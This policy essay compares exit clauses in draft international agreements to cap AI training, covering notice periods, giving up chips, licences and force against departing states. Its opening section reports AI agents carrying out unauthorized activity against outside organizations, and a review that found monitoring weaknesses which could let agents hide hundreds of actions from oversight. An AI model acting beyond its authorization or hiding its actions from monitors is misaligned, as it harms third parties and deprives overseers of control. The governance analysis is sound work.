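These pauses are evidence that developers can restrain themselves. Both companies interrupted valuable work while their competitors were free to continue, and OpenAI found and repaired serious weaknesses that it might otherwise have missed. Anthropic's revised policy says the company would consider a step like its pause but does not require one. The pauses only slightly weaken the argument that no company can stop alone without losing ground, because Anthropic had worried about competitors overtaking it during a long delay, and eleven days or even several weeks is too short to test that.

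The companies also had their own reasons to stop. A developer whose models break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, government investigations and lost customers, so it would want to fix the problem whether or not it had promised to. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

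OpenAI also decided by itself what to stop and when it was safe to restart. It had said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it did not let anyone else judge whether it had met that condition. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before that disclosure, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published a review from earlier in the year that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

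The pauses show that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to, but not that a voluntary limit holds once the developer would rather continue. Japan wanted larger battleships from 1934 but didn't lay one down until its treaty obligations ended. By contrast, no AI company has stayed paused because of a promise when it believed it was ready to resume. OpenAI could have come closer to this in September by publishing its conditions for restarting and letting METR or Redwood confirm that it had met them before it resumed training.

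## Exit clauses in draft agreements to limit AI

Researchers, not governments, have written the existing exit clauses for limits on AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a worldwide cap that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two later proposals cover exit in detail and differ on most of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a departing state to wait twelve months and give up its AI chips. Finke's proposal would shorten the wait to four months and let the state keep its chips.

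| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the agreement | Unlimited | Five years |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a departing state | It removes or disables its large clusters | It keeps them |
| After exit | Open to "Protective Actions", including force | No special measures |
| If the parties can't agree to relax the limit | The limit stays | The limit ends, unless they agree to extend it |

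### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their agreement would postpone it until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under it would coordinate the monitoring. The main limits are:

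- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

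The draft sets the ban below the size of leading models because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous one. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also prohibits research that would let developers get the same results with less computation.

### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of the draft repeats the supreme-interests clause almost word for word and sets the notice period at twelve months. Unlike the NPT, it requires a departing state to notify only the agreement's own technical body, and the state does not have to name the events that made it leave.

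The rest of the article is new. During the twelve months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or disable them permanently. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version of the article with the same terms.

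Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The nearest precedent is probably a 2005 European Union proposal, never added to the NPT, that a state leaving the treaty should give up the nuclear equipment it had imported. Article XV would go further, since a departing state would also lose chips it had made itself.

A state that kept its chips would be breaking the agreement while still a party to it, and leaving would not cancel that breach.

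The draft does not suspend a departing council member's vote, so if the United States were leaving, it could reject every country proposed to hold its chips. It could then comply only by destroying them. Unlike an amendment to the NPT, an amendment to this agreement binds every party as soon as the Executive Council agrees to it. If the United States and China rewrote the limits, a smaller member such as India or France could escape the new terms only by leaving the agreement, and it would lose its chips.

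### A five-year limit with conditions to follow

Finke assumes a less orderly world in which China and the NATO members sign, some states with a smaller but real capacity to develop AI do not, and no party can switch off another's chips. The parties would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

His agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

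A deadlock therefore has opposite effects under the two drafts. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue if the United States and China disagree, so a government that wants them relaxed has to persuade its rival or leave. Under Finke's draft, a government that wants to be free of the limit only has to refuse every condition and wait for it to lapse. New START ended in a similar way. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could approve the conditions, which would stop a single reluctant state from ending the agreement.

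### What should raise the limit?

Finke's most important criterion for judging possible conditions is how accurately they track the danger. He also considers how much freedom they leave states, how easily the parties can verify them and whether earlier treaties used them successfully.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safer. It also lets companies spend the last months preparing larger training runs and lobbying against renewal. Another possible condition is a period without serious accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A quiet period with small models would also be weak evidence that larger ones are safe. Governments could instead exempt a single worldwide AI project and keep everyone else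 under the limit. This would reduce competition, but they would have to create a body that might become more powerful than they are.

The only kind of condition Finke rates highly for accuracy is progress in safety research and in society's readiness. He could not say exactly what progress should count, so he would leave that question to the new organization. In one of his examples, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, the limit would have risen because of a safeguard that did not work.

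The 1936 naval treaty had a much simpler trigger. Its limit on battleship guns would rise automatically if a power refused to accept that limit by a set date, and anyone could see whether Japan had signed. Finke surveys the 1922 naval treaty but not this one, although it is a closer precedent for his idea than any treaty he covers.

A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of Finke's five-year term would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Progress might slow if nobody could run large experiments, but Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under his cap. His organization would need the power to lower the limit as well as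 raise it. The MIRI draft gives the head of its technical body that power for thirty days in an emergency, after which the Executive Council has to approve the change.

### Four months or twelve?

Finke bases his four-month notice period on a hypothetical race with a state outside the agreement. The outsider has been far behind, but it acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the limit before the outsider can overtake them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began could resume training about when the outsider was ready. The fastest schedule for a gigawatt-sized centre, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is twelve months.

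He adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Nau, so most of those agreements required a longer wait. Four months is therefore not abnormally short, but the comparison can't show that it is right for AI, because those agreements covered all kinds of subjects.

The argument about construction times works only if the limit is near the size of the largest current training runs, as Finke assumes. An outsider could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without a gigawatt of power. A thousand chips could do it in about a month and would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices (arithmetic). Under the MIRI limit, four months' notice of withdrawal would therefore be too long for a party to stay ahead.

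The notice period may also be too short to protect the remaining parties from the departing state, a purpose for which they want as much time as possible. Finke was thinking mostly of states outside the treaty. The MIRI draft would deal with those states by denying them chips, and its notice period is aimed at the departing state. If a treaty has strong controls on chip sales, the longer period makes more sense, because the race Finke fears would start slowly and in plain view.

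Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and to the disputes over the American exit from the ABM Treaty and North Korea's from the NPT. The naval treaty did bind its members for a fixed term, which partly supports him. But the parties, which would own most of the world's AI chips, could also be a danger. If one cheated, another might need to respond, and without an exit clause it would have to rely on the general law of breach, under which it could suspend the treaty but not end it.

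He also suggests that the rise of an outsider could count as a fundamental change of circumstances. That seems unlikely, because the change has to be one the parties did not foresee, and they would have discussed this one when they decided to omit the clause.

Finke's appendix comparing earlier treaties contains two mistakes. It gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote, requires three, so Finke's own notice period is longer than the NPT's, not shorter. He also writes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, although the Security Council never ruled on that. Neither mistake affects his reasoning about data centres.

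### Seven hours

A notice period achieves little if the chips stay where they are. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of chips.

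| Chips the state still has | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years |

A state that gave twelve months' notice and kept 100,000 chips could exceed the MIRI limit on the first day after it left. Other governments could use the notice period to negotiate, prepare sanctions or get ready to train their own models, but they would have almost no time to stop the state once it had left. By comparison, the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal wanted Iran to need a year after a violation to produce enough material for one bomb.

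A state that did not intend to observe the notice period could move just as fast. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In 36 hours, 100,000 chips could complete five runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Only inspectors or instruments already inside the data centre could detect the runs in time.

These times are the shortest possible. The state would also need data, working software and experienced staff, and developers usually make many trial runs before a large one. If the agreement had prohibited the relevant research for years, much of the expertise might have been lost. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, since that figure was chosen to leave a margin.

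If the state gives up its chips, it has to replace them before it can start. Judging by Finke's figures, building a large data centre would take at least four months, and obtaining the chips would probably take longer. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The coalition would probably control both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A state that left while others still had chips would probably need less time, because it could smuggle some in.

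A state could also hide some chips before it left the agreement. The authors think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A state that hid 1,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. Removing the chips would therefore protect a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP much better than the limit the draft sets.

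Under the draft, the Executive Council may cap the yearly production of AI chips so that no member can stockpile them for use after withdrawal. Before a member buys chip-making equipment, the council must also consider the risk that that member will later withdraw.

### Would governments give up their chips?

In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI argues that members would gain little by leaving. Non-members could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment, while members could use theirs under supervision. A state that left without its chips would be no worse off than one that had never joined.

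This offer is reasonable for a country that imports its chips but poor for the United States, whose companies design most of them. If the United States stayed out, there would be no coalition to deny it anything, so by joining it would give up a freedom it could otherwise keep. China has its own, less advanced chip industry and would have to hand over the factory equipment as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it.

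MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or public pressure suddenly creates it. That could happen, but the clause would have to remain in force after the next election. Trump left the Iran deal and revoked Biden's order on AI without any new crisis, because he had never agreed with them. A president who thought the danger was exaggerated would be the most likely to leave the agreement and the least willing to ship American chips abroad when leaving.

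Article XV also weakens two of the usual arguments for exit clauses, that they encourage states to join and that they give states an alternative to cheating. A state that left would lose the chips that run its existing AI services as well as those it might use for training. This would do it so much harm that it may prefer to stay and hide some of its chips.

Negotiators could ask less of a departing state by letting it keep its chips if it first gave up its fast networking equipment. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, and the MIRI draft already allows inspectors to require slow cables so that a cluster can run models but not train them. Giving up the equipment would delay the state for less time than losing the chips would, but a government might agree to it. For countries that import their chips, the seller could write a right of return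 into the contract, as Japan once proposed for nuclear equipment.

### Force against a state that has left

Under the MIRI draft, a state that has left remains subject to Article XII, which lets a party take Protective Actions against any country if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions include seizing chips, bombing data centres and sabotage by hacking. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain its action publicly and stop once the threat is over, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

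Duties during a state's notice period raise little legal difficulty, because the state is still a party. Using force against it after it has left is harder to justify. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, and it overrides any conflicting treaty, so a group of states cannot give itself a right to bomb a country by writing one into an agreement. The target's earlier signature doesn't help much, since a state can normally withdraw its consent to foreign military action, and giving notice would clearly withdraw it.

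Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence could appear so quickly that states must act first. Some governments accept that a state may strike to stop an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and the country running it may not intend to harm anyone. The argument would be stronger if the target country's own scientists agreed that the model would probably escape control and kill people everywhere. Few governments believe this today, and declaring it in a treaty would not make it true.

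States might also use the power too freely. The draft presumes that unauthorized training above its limits aims at superintelligence. If that presumption covers former members, one could become a target for training a model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in August 2025. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

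Resolution 1718, cited as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, supports only part of the proposal. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea but did not authorize force, and it acted under the UN Charter, not the NPT. The Council could do the same to a state that left an AI agreement, but not to the United States or China, since each has a veto. The Council also acted only after North Korea had tested a bomb, and a similar delay over AI would mean acting after the dangerous model existed.

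Article XII might still be useful as a promise between the two main powers. China would agree in advance not to treat it as aggression if the United States disabled a data centre in a third country. That would make a wider war less likely, and might also deter the third country. Neither power could safely use the article against the other, because both have nuclear weapons.

### Switches, licences and chips held abroad

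Scher and colleagues also describe three ways to make leaving physically harder, though none is part of the exit clause in their draft.

Under the first, the United States and China would install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This would work within minutes and without bombing. But each government would give its rival the power to wreck a growing part of its economy, and the rival might threaten to use it in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan. A hacker or a false alarm could also trigger the switches. In the worst case, a state would secretly remove the switches from its own clusters and then shut down everyone else's, leaving it alone in the race. Like missile defences, the switches would be most valuable to the side that struck first. Nobody could fully test a permanent switch without destroying the chips, so a government could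 not be sure that it would work.

Expiring licences seem safer. Manufacturers would build a lock into each new chip that would stop the chip working unless several parties regularly renewed its licence. If a state left the agreement, the others would stop renewing the licences for its chips. Nobody would have to order a shutdown, and the parties could correct a mistake by reissuing the licence. Finke mentions related proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but he does not rely on them.

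With the 100,000 chips assumed above, a 30-day licence would allow just over 10²⁶ FLOP before it expired, and even a one-day licence would allow about 3.5 × 10²⁴, more than three times the MIRI limit (arithmetic). To protect that limit, a licence would have to expire in less than seven hours or cap the number of operations instead of the time. Parties could also withhold renewals to put pressure on a state that had no plan to leave, so the agreement would need to prevent any single government from blocking renewals.

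The locks are not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They hope engineers could then fit them to existing chips within one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. A state that had left the agreement would have its chips in its own buildings and unlimited time to break the locks.

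The third idea, keeping important clusters in other countries, needs no new technology. If a state left the agreement, the host could cut the power or seize the chips. Many companies already rent computing power from distant data centres, so this would suit smaller states that do not own large clusters. The United States and China would find it harder to accept, because they would have to agree on hosts that both trusted, build enormous new power supplies there and expose sensitive data to foreign governments. The hosts would also gain leverage over both countries and might become targets in a war.

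Chip licences that expire quickly look like the best of these options, with inspectors on site until engineers have developed such licences. This approach would give a departing state less time to exploit its chips, and it would not give the state's rival a weapon.

### A limit on release is easier to escape

Both proposals mainly limit training. Finke expects developers to remain free to deploy models at least as powerful as today's. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise also have to control the use of AI, which would require more intrusive inspections.

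Suppose a treaty let a developer train a powerful model but prohibited its release. Once the developer's country had left the treaty, the developer could offer the model to the public the same day, without a new training run. Much of the hardware needed for training would no longer matter, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run it on chips somewhere else.

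A model's weights can be copied quickly. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, which an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second could send abroad in about four and a half hours. Article XV requires a departing state to be unable to deploy dangerous AI, but it names only chips and chip-making equipment as assets. It should also name weights, though inspectors still could not prove that the state had deleted every copy.

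If a government leaves a treaty and then changes its mind, the way companies have released their models makes a large difference. If a company runs a model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, the government could order the company to switch it off. If the company publishes the weights, people will copy them and no one can get them all back. The MIRI draft therefore lets people keep using models that are already public, and only limits how much further training they may do.

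Relaxing a limit on release is riskier than relaxing one on training. If the parties raise a training cap too far, they can lower it again to stop developers from training more such models, and those already trained may still be in a few guarded data centres. If they allow developers to publish a model's weights and then discover a danger, a stricter rule will come too late for that model because others will already have copies. Negotiators could require a trial period in which developers offer a model only through their own computers, and allow publication only if nothing serious goes wrong.

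A long notice period would also help more here than it does for training. Other countries could use the time to repair the software that a model is good at attacking, or to prepare treatments for diseases that it might help someone spread. Because the model would already exist, they would know which one to prepare for, and the developer could let them test it before the notice ran out.
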